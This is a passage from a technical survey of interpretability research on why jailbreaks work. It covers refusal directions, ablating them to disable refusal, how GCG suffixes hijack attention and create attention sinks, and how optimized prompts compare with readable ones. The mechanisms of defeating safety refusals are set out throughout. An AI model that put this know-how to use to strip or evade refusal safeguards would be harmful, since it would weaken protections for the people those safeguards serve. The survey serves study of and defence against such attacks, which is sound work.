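Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with an average of (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (4, 3), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ is (0.8, 0.6). A harmful request with the activation (6, 2) lies 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 units along the direction. Removing the direction leaves (6, 2) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6), which lies 0 units along it. A harmless request at (1, 2) lies 2 units along the direction. Adding $r$ moves it to (5, 5), which lies 7 units along, further than the average harmful request at 5.8. Neither operation changes the part of the activation at right angles to $r$, so they keep any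 information stored there.

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the removal test on four models. Without intervention, these models gave harmful answers to at most 2.5% of the harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction raised the share to 92% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Gemma 2 2B, but only to 66.5% for Llama 2 7B and 60% for Gemma 2 9B. Some of the remaining responses may be neither refusals nor harmful answers. Even so, a single direction seems to control refusal more completely in some models than in others.

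### One suffix in one small model

Editing activations by hand can switch refusal off, but this doesn't show that suffixes work the same way. To find out, Arditi and colleagues took a suffix that worked on many harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model. They compared each request alone, with random tokens added, and with the optimized suffix added.

At the final token, activations for harmful requests without a suffix lay far along the refusal direction. Adding random tokens made little difference. With the optimized suffix, the activations lay only about as far along the direction as those for harmless requests.

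The researchers then asked which parts of the network normally produce the refusal signal at that position. Attention in each layer consists of several parallel heads, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. They measured a head's contribution to refusal by how far its output lies along $\hat r$, and examined the eight heads that contribute most. On plain requests, these heads attend mainly to the request, and appending random tokens hardly changes this. With the optimized suffix, their attention moves from the request to the suffix, and their output along the refusal direction drops.

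The two findings fit together because a head's attention weights add up to one, so attention that goes to the suffix can't go to the request. Later tokens can't change the activations at earlier positions, so anything the model computes at the request's tokens, including whether the request is harmful, is the same with or without the suffix. The suffix can only change how much of that information reaches later positions.

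This analysis covers one suffix and one model with 1.8 billion parameters. Because it only took measurements, it doesn't establish that the shift in attention causes the drop in the refusal signal. Later work has still relied on it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, left GCG out of its study of how attacks affect refusal because this analysis already existed. Suitable suffixes can also be hard to find. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models it studied, so it used existing suffixes from elsewhere.

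Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest follow-up on suffixes in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They applied GCG and three kinds of readable jailbreaks (prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer what it would otherwise refuse) to 400 harmful requests on three models. For each method, they averaged the change in activation between the original request and its modified version over the successful attacks. For all four methods, this change pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would predict in all but the earliest layers. So the drop isn't limited to Qwen 1.8B, though Arditi and colleagues' analysis of attention heads still depends on that one model.

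### One direction or several?

The difference of two averages is always a single vector, even if several mechanisms produce refusal, so other directions might also control it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, with as little effect as possible on harmless requests.

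The resulting directions are somewhat more specific to refusal than the difference of means, which evidently picks up other things too. Gemma 2 2B normally scores 55.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowered its score to 47.8, while removing the optimized one lowered it to 51.4.

Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for whole regions of directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

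$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ basis vectors $b_i$ at right angles to each other, except for the zero vector. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight would push against refusal. In all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which sampled directions controlled refusal. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones, possibly because their activations have more dimensions to begin with.

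Two directions at right angles might still belong to the same mechanism. When the researchers removed one direction, activations in later layers also moved less along the other, because later layers compute their output from the output of earlier ones. They therefore searched for directions that pass a stricter test, in which removing either direction must not change activations along the other at any layer. They found several, each with less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing any one alone, as we would expect if they belong to separate mechanisms.

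A gradient search can find directions that work when someone edits the activations but that the model never uses on real text. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues ran GCG with an added term that rewarded suppressing one of the independent directions. It found suffixes that did so, which shows that input text can affect that direction. But because the added term rewarded this effect, the result doesn't show whether ordinary suffixes work the same way. There is also some doubt about whether the directions are independent, since the search that found them used target responses from a model steered with the original refusal direction.

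Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety, for example because a question is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means parallel, 0 means at right angles), so the directions are clearly different but related.

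Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused, but the style of refusal differed. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led to reminders that it isn't, while those from safety requests led to mentions of harm or the law. In the main results, the directions were added so strongly that the models refused almost everything, including harmless requests, which would have hidden any difference in refusal rate. Better evidence that the effects are similar comes from adding the directions more weakly, which gave broadly the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals across directions.

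To explain the similarity, Joad and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some refusal features are common to many categories, and others are specific to one topic or style. The 11 directions would then be different mixtures that all contain the shared features.

The removal results are harder to interpret. Removing the direction for general safety refusals from Gemma 2 9B ended 1.8% of refusals across a mixed set of requests, whereas removing a direction computed from all 11 categories ended 81.1%. Coalson and Hong removed a difference-of-means direction from a Gemma model of the same size and got harmful answers to 60% of requests. The mixed set includes refusals unrelated to safety, but this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The refusal direction one computes probably depends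 a great deal on the choice of prompts, layer and token position.

### Detecting harm and refusing

The refusal direction is also ambiguous because it is calculated from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so this difference could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the model's refusal, or both.

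*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the last token of the template that follows it, by whether the model would refuse. Comparing harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction, which differs from the refusal direction.

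To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the model had to use a word that normally signals agreement to label a request harmful. Pushing the activations of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

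This result holds better in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it initially seemed to reverse 23%, but it reversed none in a stricter test that matched the size of the push and used random directions as a control.

The evidence that the two directions separate in the later layers is more consistent. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines one multilingual model and reports that the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal is at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions are closest around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and diverge in its late layers. Wu, Xie and colleagues also found them nearly independent in the deep layers of three models in *Knowing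 without Acting* (2026). In early layers, however, their two directions were almost opposite, perhaps because they extracted them differently.

A model can have separate directions for harm and refusal and still refuse nearly every time it detects harm. Wu and colleagues pushed three models along the harm direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B refused more than 93% of the prompts they interpreted as harmful. Llama 3.1 8B interpreted 42% of the prompts as harmful but refused fewer than one in ten of those.

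A jailbreak could act on either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of readable jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that assign the model a persona without rules lowered activation along the refusal direction but left it high along the harmfulness direction. Prompts from PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, did the reverse. Prompts that hide the request in program code lowered both.

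The PAIR result appears to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR prompts, like GCG suffixes, move activations away from the refusal direction. The results may differ because the two groups measured at different token positions. Yu and colleagues measured at the last token of the user's turn. If that is close to where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, the feature Yu and colleagues call refusal may partly measure harmfulness. The same uncertainty applies to their result for suffixes.

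Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that any single explanation covers all jailbreaks. For each successful jailbreak, they looked for the smallest set of feature values that would make the model refuse again when copied from the plain request's run. A Llama chat model needed about six changes on average. In later layers, nearly all the changes were at punctuation and template tokens, the same region where Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal signal drop. This is compatible with a shared final step, since different features could all feed into the same refusal direction.

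### A model with several refusal directions

In ordinary models, lowering one refusal direction is apparently enough for an attack to succeed, even if other directions can also cause refusal. Coalson and Hong found that all six attack methods they studied lowered the difference-of-means direction substantially, by up to 83%, and that removing this direction disabled most refusals.

They then retrained Llama 3 8B in ten rounds. In each round they blocked the refusal directions found so far, so that the model had to learn to refuse in another way. Five of the ten resulting directions were clearly active on harmful requests. The researchers ran the attacks against the retrained model and measured how much each one lowered these five:

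| Attack on the retrained model | Directions 1–2 | Directions 3–5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (unreadable suffixes) | 10–15% lower | 10–15% lower | 1.0% |
| AutoDAN (readable, evolved from human-written templates) | 53–58% lower | 25–45% lower | 0.0% |
| PAIR (readable, reworded by another model) | 53–58% lower | 25–45% lower | 1.5% |

On plain harmful requests, the cosine between the activations and each of the five directions was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless requests. The readable attacks lowered the cosines for the first two directions to about 0.03 or 0.04, close to the harmless level. The suffixes left all five cosines at 0.06 or above.

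Nearly all of these suffixes failed, so the averages describe unsuccessful suffixes and don't show that suffixes in general hardly rely on suppression. Only two of 200 requests succeeded (1.0%), compared with 17.5% on the model before retraining. Suppression along these directions couldn't have made the suffixes succeed anyway, because removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong suspect that the retrained model also refuses by means that no single direction captures.

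The attacks may differ because GCG selects suffixes that make the target reply more probable. In a model where lowering a refusal direction no longer does this, GCG's search does not favor suffixes that lower it. Readable attacks lower the directions through their content, such as a role-play scenario, whether or not this helps. On this reading, suffixes suppress the refusal direction in ordinary models because doing so makes the target reply more probable. Measuring the directions on the two suffixes that succeeded against the retrained model would test this more directly, but two cases are too few to learn much from.

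### Is suppression the cause or a trace?

A successful suffix could lower activation along the refusal direction even if that drop isn't what makes the model comply. Zhao and colleagues' finding about the last template token makes this a serious possibility. If activations at that token reflect what the model is about to do, they will show a low refusal signal whenever it is about to comply, whatever the reason. Yu and colleagues measured the change in activation only for successful attacks, which almost guarantees such a result.

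Yu and colleagues therefore intervened. They ran the models on successful attacks, including GCG suffixes, and reset the refusal direction to its average value on unmodified harmful requests:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h) + \bar r$$

Here $\bar r$ is that average, expressed as a vector along $\hat r$. In the two-dimensional example, plain harmful requests lie 5.8 units along the direction on average. Suppose a suffix produces the activation (2, 1), which lies only 2.2 units along it. Resetting adds the missing 3.6 units and gives (4.88, 3.16). In all three models, resetting the activations stopped nearly all the attacks and did not reduce the quality of the models' text.

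This shows that the attacks can't succeed while the refusal direction stays at its usual level, but it doesn't quite show that they work by lowering that level. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring it could produce a refusal however the suffix works. If a suffix made the model comply in some other way and the level fell only as a side effect, restoring it might still trigger a refusal.

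To separate cause from trace, one also has to run the test in reverse. For each request, measure how much the suffix lowers the refusal direction:

$$d = \hat r^{\top}\big(h_{\text{plain}} - h_{\text{suffix}}\big)$$

The next step is to run the plain request without the suffix and subtract $d\,\hat r$ at the same layer and position. If the model complies, a drop of this size is enough on its own to prevent refusal. If it still refuses, the suffix must also have some other effect. Subtracting vectors of the same size in random directions is a necessary control, because any large disturbance might stop a model from refusing.

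The removal experiments come close to this reverse test, but they delete the direction completely and at every position. A suffix can't do that because it comes after the request and can't affect the request's tokens.

Researchers have used parts of this design on other kinds of input. Coalson and Hong studied an attack that reverses the order of the words in a request. On a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training, the attack succeeded 82% of the time and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activation cut the attack's success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports the same pattern in 13 selected cases where questioning had weakened a model's refusal. Restoring the lost activation along the refusal direction brought refusal back in 11 of them, while a random change of the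 same size did so in one. These controls rule out that any disturbance restores refusal, but the objection about the yoga question still applies.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studies words that make a model more likely to refuse when someone adds them to the end of a text. In eight models, pushing against the refusal direction removed between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals these words caused. Pushing the original texts along the direction raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, whereas pushes of the same size in random directions changed it by at most 0.02. The refusal direction is clearly a cause of the extra refusals, but it may not be the only one. The pushes were one and a half times as large as the average shift the words produce, yet in the Llama model they removed less than half of the effect.

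The evidence so far indicates that suppressing the refusal direction is probably one reason suffixes work in ordinary models, since removing the direction is usually enough to end refusal and restoring it blocks the attacks. The same two-way test on GCG suffixes would show how much of their effect depends on the refusal direction. The test would be most informative if it included optimized suffixes that fail, because if those suppress the direction as much as the successful ones, something other than suppression must determine whether a suffix works.

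## How does a suffix's influence reach the model's answer?

Arditi and colleagues saw attention move from the request to the suffix in Qwen 1.8B, which suggests where in the network a suffix might lower the refusal signal, but they only took measurements. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) intervened on the attention itself. They studied GCG suffixes, mainly on Gemma 2 2B.

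### The route from suffix to reply

Because an MLP processes each token position separately, only attention moves information between positions. At position $i$, each attention head computes a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Here $u_j$ is a vector the head extracts from the activation at position $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one.

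In a chat prompt with a suffix, the request comes first, then the suffix, then the template tokens, and finally the reply. The model predicts the first token of the reply from the activation at the last template token. The suffix can affect how the reply starts because the template tokens can attend to it, and it can affect the rest of the reply because the reply's own tokens can attend to it directly. The words the model has already produced also affect what comes next.

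Chat models seem to collect information about a request in the template tokens that follow it, right next to where a suffix sits. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were missing, even though the request itself was complete. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that safety decisions in a range of chat models depend too heavily on the information gathered in these tokens.

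### Blocking the route and copying its result

Attention knockout tests whether a route matters by blocking it. It sets the scores $s_{ij}$ for chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. The suffix stays in the prompt, but the chosen positions can no longer attend to it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from later tokens to the suffix and found that the attack depends critically on the final template tokens attending to it. When this attention is blocked, the reply's direct attention to the suffix can't make up for the loss.

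The researchers also ran the knockout on replies that already began with agreement. GCG usually searches for suffixes that make an agreeable opening probable, and such an opening makes a refusal less likely whatever comes before it. In the ordinary test, the knockout could therefore make an attack fail just by keeping the model from writing the opening. When the opening is supplied, any remaining effect of the knockout must come from blocking something else the suffix does.

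Knockout can show that a route is necessary, but not that it is enough. To test the second, Ben-Tov and colleagues used patching on matched pairs of prompts, copying activations from a run where the attack works into a matching run where it doesn't. If the model then complies, the copied activations were enough to change its behavior, given everything else in the prompt. From these experiments, they conclude that a "shallow, critical mechanism" drives the attack, and that it runs from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply.

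When a knockout removes the suffix's share of the attention, the request's share grows. If the attack then fails, the reason could be that the template tokens no longer receive a misleading signal from the suffix, or that they now receive more information about the request. Patching doesn't separate these two explanations either, because the copied activations reflect both what the suffix added and what it displaced.

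### The dominance score

Attention weights alone don't reveal how much a token contributes. A token with half the attention adds almost nothing if its vector $u_j$ is very short, and a token with little attention can add a lot if its vector is long. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measure how much of the attention output each part of the prompt supplies. Suppose that $Y$ is the attention output at a template position in some layer, and $Y_S$ is the part of it that comes from a group of tokens $S$, such as the suffix. The dominance of that group is

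$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

This is the length of the group's contribution along the total, as a fraction of the total's length. The parts $Y_S$ add up to $Y$, so the scores add up to one. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

| Source | Contribution | Dot product with the total | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (4, 2) | 22 | 0.88 |
| Request | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.04 |
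| All other tokens | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.16 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 25 | 1.00 |

The request has a negative score because its contribution points slightly against the total. So a score isn't quite a percentage, and another group could score above one.

Any text placed between the request and the template will attract some attention, so a high score for GCG suffixes means little without a comparison. The researchers compared them with random text, irrelevant text, formatting and handwritten adversarial text. GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens unusually strongly, which the extra tokens and their position can't explain. The most interesting comparison is with the handwritten text, which was also meant to make the model comply but dominates the template tokens less.

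Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on many more requests than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a suffix more universal if it works on more of the harmful requests that weren't used to find it, and they found that more universal suffixes had higher dominance.

The example above suggests a reason. If the request is replaced with one that contributes (0, −1), the total changes from (4, 3) to (5, 1). The cosine between these totals is 0.90, so the template token receives nearly the same signal for both requests. If the suffix contributes only (1, 0.5), the totals for the two requests are (1, 1.5) and (2, −0.5), and their cosine is 0.34. A suffix therefore has to suit the particular request unless it dominates the total enough to produce much the same result for any request.

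The model can still answer the request, probably because the reply's tokens can attend directly to the request's tokens, where a suffix can't change anything the model computed. The template tokens could therefore lose most of the information that leads to refusal while the reply still gets its subject from the request.

Dominance correlates with universality, but suffixes that are good at suppressing refusal might also have high dominance for some unrelated reason. The mitigation experiment is better evidence that dominance matters. When Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed it inside the model, attack success fell by at least half, with minimal loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The small loss suggests that ordinary tasks rarely require one stretch of text to dominate the template tokens so strongly. Some attacks still succeeded, either because the suppression was incomplete or because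 those suffixes worked in another way.

A high dominance score also doesn't show what the suffix's contribution does. A suffix could dominate the template tokens and make the model more likely to refuse. The score also covers only the attention output, not what was already in the residual stream or what the MLPs add afterwards. To explain an attack, researchers have to combine dominance with a measure of the contribution's direction, for example relative to the refusal direction.

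### Attention to the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention a harmful request loses when a suffix is added. For each attention head, they added up the attention from the prompt's last token to the request, then divided it by the same total for the request alone. They optimized 60-token suffixes for 100 requests on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

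On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. So adding 60 tokens that GCG had not yet optimized reduced attention to the request by about a fifth, and optimizing them removed more than half of what remained. The ratio also dropped significantly on the other three models. These results extend the observation to models several times larger than Gemma 2 2B.

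Readable attacks also reduce attention to the request. Hu and colleagues examined AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example conversations where a model complies. Both add a lot of text, which would dilute attention by itself, so they controlled for length by replacing a random share of the added tokens with the letter "x". As they replaced fewer tokens, attention to the request fell and attack success rose.

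This shows that the particular tokens matter, not just how many there are. But replacing tokens destroys everything about an attack, including its meaning, so the experiment can't show that the loss of attention causes the success. Long runs of the same letter may not be a neutral baseline either. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues studied why models asked to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text, and linked this to an unusual pattern of attention.

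If attacks reduce attention to the request and this matters, restoring attention should help. Hu and colleagues tried to do so by dividing all the scores for the prompt's tokens by a number $T$ below one before computing the weights:

$$\alpha'_{ij} \propto \exp(s_{ij}/T)$$

This exaggerates the differences between tokens. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their ordinary weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With $T = 0.5$, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12.

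The researchers tested this on several kinds of attacks, all of which had succeeded on the unmodified models. On average, 51% still succeeded, from 28% on Gemma 2 9B to 75% on Mistral 7B. In a standard comparison of replies to ordinary instructions, the models' average win rate against an older model fell from 83.2% to 80.7%.

This is only weak support for the idea that attacks work by drawing attention away from the request. Sharpening favors whichever tokens already have the highest scores, and in a successful attack those may well belong to the suffix. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the defence could then work by making the model attend so little to the request that it loses track of what it was asked. If an attack fails for this reason, we can't learn from it whether restoring attention brings refusal back. Suppressing the suffix's contribution, as Ben-Tov and colleagues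 did, is a more direct test.

### Optimized tokens before the request

Most research on GCG places the optimized tokens after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, also ran the search with the tokens in front, on five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each and 100 harmful requests. These are the success rates when each string stayed in the position it was optimized for:

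| Model | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

Optimized tokens clearly don't need to sit next to the template. Some strings also worked in the position for which they were not optimized.

For the successful attacks, Eddoubi and colleagues then compared how strongly the target reply's tokens attend to the optimized tokens and to the request. With a suffix, the later layers attend more to the optimized tokens. With a prefix, most layers attend mainly to the request even though the attack succeeds, and only the earlier layers attend more to the prefix. The researchers show this for Llama 2 and report the same trend in the other models.

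So drawing attention away from the request can't be the whole explanation for optimized inputs in general. The request's tokens come after a prefix and can attend to it, so a prefix, unlike a suffix, can change what the model computes about the request while reading it. The template tokens could then attend to the request as usual and pick up the altered information. The extra attention to prefixes in early layers would fit this explanation, though Eddoubi and colleagues didn't test it.

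The result doesn't contradict Ben-Tov and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the reply's tokens, while the mechanism for suffixes acts at the template tokens. Their measure, attention weights, also ignores the length and direction of the vectors. A prefix could have a high dominance score at the template despite receiving modest attention from the reply. Calculating dominance for successful prefixes would show whether this happens. One could also test whether prefixes work through the request by blocking attention from the request's tokens to the prefix and seeing whether the attack fails.

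### Why do these particular tokens attract so much attention?

None of these experiments explains why a garbled string would contribute more to the template tokens than a clear sentence does. If dominating those tokens makes the target reply more probable, GCG will tend to find strings that dominate them, but only if the model is built so that such strings exist.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) offers a partial answer. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning would justify. Typical sinks are the marker at the start of a text, punctuation and the template tokens of chat models. The study finds that tokens in optimized suffixes are prone to becoming sinks. Weakening these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening them increased it. The results hold for several models and several methods of finding suffixes, not only GCG.

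Sinks are a normal part of language models. Gu, Pang and colleagues found them in models of this type, even small ones, across many kinds of input. Yona and colleagues describe them as crucial for fluent text. A suffix that creates sinks would therefore act through a mechanism the model uses all the time, which would explain how tokens can be influential without having a relevant meaning. Sinks might also be related to the prominence of punctuation among the influential tokens in evil twins, although those experiments didn't measure sinks.

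A sink could help an attack by using up attention, leaving less for the request, or by adding something harmful of its own. If it only used up attention and its vector $u_j$ was short, it would have little dominance. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that the sinks' own contributions lower the activation along the refusal direction a little more with each layer. This agrees well with the high dominance of GCG suffixes, but it doesn't rule out that the loss of attention to the request also plays a part.

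According to *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the attack's tokens suppress a small set of attention heads, mostly in early layers. Suppressing a few of the early heads was enough to make models answer requests they normally refuse. Heads in the middle layers still responded to harmful content, so even a successful attack doesn't remove all information about harm from the later positions.

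An experiment could separate the two effects of a sink by varying attention weights and vectors independently. The model would run once on a request with a successful suffix and once with the same number of random tokens in place of the suffix. The experimenter would then combine the attention weights from the successful run with the vectors $u_j$ that the random tokens produce, and test whether the model complies. If it does, the loss of attention to the request is enough to cause compliance. The reverse combination, with the suffix's vectors and the random run's weights, would show whether the suffix's contribution works without the extra attention.

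Even that wouldn't explain why one garbled string becomes a strong sink and another doesn't. A head's score $s_{ij}$ is a dot product between a query vector computed from the template token and a key vector computed from the suffix token. A full explanation would identify which features of the suffix make its keys match the template's queries, and show that removing those features removes both the attention and the effect on refusal. The content view would gain some support if ordinary instructions also activate those features, whereas a match made up of many small, unrelated overlaps would favor interference.

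## Do unreadable and readable prompts activate the same internal features?

The experiments on refusal and attention each followed one signal through the network. A broader approach is to take an unreadable prompt and a readable one that lead a model to the same output, and compare everything they activate. If the unreadable prompt works through ordinary features, the two prompts should share many of them, and removing the shared features should weaken both. If it works by a separate route, they should share few, and researchers should be able to disable one prompt without weakening the other.

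The prompts' activations must differ in the first layers because the tokens differ, and must have something in common by the last layer because the output is the same. Comparing the layers in between is more informative, as is testing whether the differences there affect the output.

### Separate pathways in small models

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared three kinds of prompt that ask for facts, such as which continent a place is on. One human-written prompt puts "belongs to the continent of" after the place name. For the same task, the AutoPrompt search produced "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". Each continuous prompt consists of five optimized vectors that need not match any token in the vocabulary. On OPT-1.3b, a small open model from Meta, the human-written prompts got 28.8% of the facts right, AutoPrompt's 46.1% and the continuous ones 58.0%.

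The MLP in each layer contains thousands of intermediate units, and each prompt activates only some of them. Kervadec and colleagues measured how much the sets of units activated by two prompts overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same type scored 33 to 66, while prompts of different types scored 13 to 26. A simple classifier could also distinguish any two types using the activations at any layer.

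In OPT-1.3b, pairs of human-written prompts that activated more of the same units also tended to produce more similar answers, with a correlation of 0.60. When one prompt was human-written and the other came from AutoPrompt, the correlation was only 0.13. So the two types of prompt can produce the same answer without activating many of the same units.

The researchers then asked what kind of text the distinctive units respond to. In the smaller of their two models, OPT-350m, units typical of human-written prompts responded to words like "why" and "does", and those typical of AutoPrompt responded to programming terms like "handler" and "iterator". They call the latter "non-linguistic". But they had kept only units that one type of prompt activates often and both other types activate rarely, so the method picks out differences by design. Only four AutoPrompt units in each model met this criterion,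 which is little evidence for a general theory.

In OPT-1.3b, the units that AutoPrompt's prompts activated responded to more ordinary words, such as "early" and "delay", and the overlap between prompt types tended to be higher than in OPT-350m. The gap between prompt types may shrink further in larger models, though two small models are too few to establish a trend. Training matters, because AutoPrompt found almost no effective prompts for OPT-1.3b with random weights.

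Kervadec and colleagues used the gradient to select units to which the output is sensitive, but they didn't switch any units off, which would have been a stronger test of whether those units help to produce the answer. Programming terms and stray symbols will activate the units that represent them whether or not those units affect the answer.

### Removing the difference

In their study of 17 open models, Melamed and colleagues subtracted the average activation of optimized prompts at the last token from that of readable prompts. The same calculation yields the refusal direction, but they used it to find the individual dimensions in which the two kinds of prompt differ most. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, on only those dimensions. Even with very few dimensions, it separated the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. Probes performed near chance at separating readable prompts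 from other readable prompts or from random ones. If the random prompts were strings of random tokens, the near-chance result for them is surprising and suggests that the successful probes detect something more specific than gibberish.

They may partly detect the last token itself, which leaves a trace in the residual stream. Readable prompts tend to end in a full stop, but the unreadable twin of the request for a web address ends in a single token made up of a question mark, a closing bracket and a full stop.

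Melamed and colleagues zeroed the dimensions that separate optimized prompts from readable ones, one layer at a time, and checked the effect on the model's ten most probable next tokens. This did much more damage than zeroing random dimensions, but in most layers it damaged both kinds of prompt about equally. In some models the first and last layers were exceptions, with a larger effect on the output. The researchers had expected more damage to optimized prompts than to readable ones, as should happen if optimized prompts depend on a pathway of their own.

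One interpretation is that both kinds of prompt use the same dimensions with different values. Another is that the method tends to pick dimensions with large values on both. Suppose one dimension averages 40 on readable prompts and 34 on optimized ones, while another averages 0 and 2. The method ranks the first higher because its difference is larger. But setting it to zero removes these large values, so it would disrupt both kinds of prompt, whatever the difference of 6 contributes. Random dimensions are a poor control for this because most of them would have smaller values.

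A cleaner test would leave the readable prompts unchanged and shift the optimized prompts' values by the average difference, so that 34 becomes 40. If the optimized prompts still worked, the difference would be a by-product of their odd tokens. The zeroing result counts against a strong version of the separate-pathway idea, that optimized prompts depend on dimensions readable prompts hardly use.

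Melamed and colleagues also compared the model's predictions for the two kinds of prompt at each layer. They used the model's own output layer to convert each layer's activation into a probability for every token, then computed the KL divergence between each readable prompt's predictions and those of its unreadable counterpart. In chat models, the predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In models without chat training, they tended to differ more from the start.

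The twins agree at the end because the search selects them for that. It is more interesting that they agree so late, which fits Kervadec and colleagues' finding that prompts with the same answer can activate different units. But part of the divergence may come from the method, because the output layer is built to translate the final activations and its translations of the middle layers are only approximate.

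### Strange inputs with orderly effects

Different inputs could still produce the same kind of change inside a model. *Between the Bars* (2024), a short workshop paper on suffixes found by gradient-based searches, proposes that they are "bugs" that induce "features". The text is far outside the model's training distribution, even compared with strings of very similar meaning, but it changes the activations in a structured way.

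In notes on the paper, the blogger chrisg777 explains that the baseline replaces each token of an optimized suffix with the token whose embedding is closest to it, which gives a string that is almost the same to the model but no longer optimized. The optimized suffix is much less predictable to the model than this near-copy. A standard clustering algorithm, set only to sort the activations into two groups, mostly separates optimized suffixes from near-copies. Adding the average difference between these two sets of activations to the activations of plain harmful requests makes the model more likely to comply, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to comply.

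The clustering result alone is weak evidence. A working suffix and a near-copy that fails lead to different replies, so the two clusters may only reflect whether the model is about to comply or refuse. The steering result is stronger evidence because a single average difference, computed over many suffixes, changes behavior even on requests with no suffix. If each suffix worked in its own unrelated way, averaging should have cancelled out most of the differences.

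This fits the view that suffixes push activations along directions the model already uses, and the difference vector may well be close to the opposite of the refusal direction. It doesn't explain how the odd tokens produce the push. *Between the Bars* adds, in another version of its abstract, that suffixes are similar in meaning to the outputs they induce, so they may also contain some relevant content.

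### Do suffixes share features?

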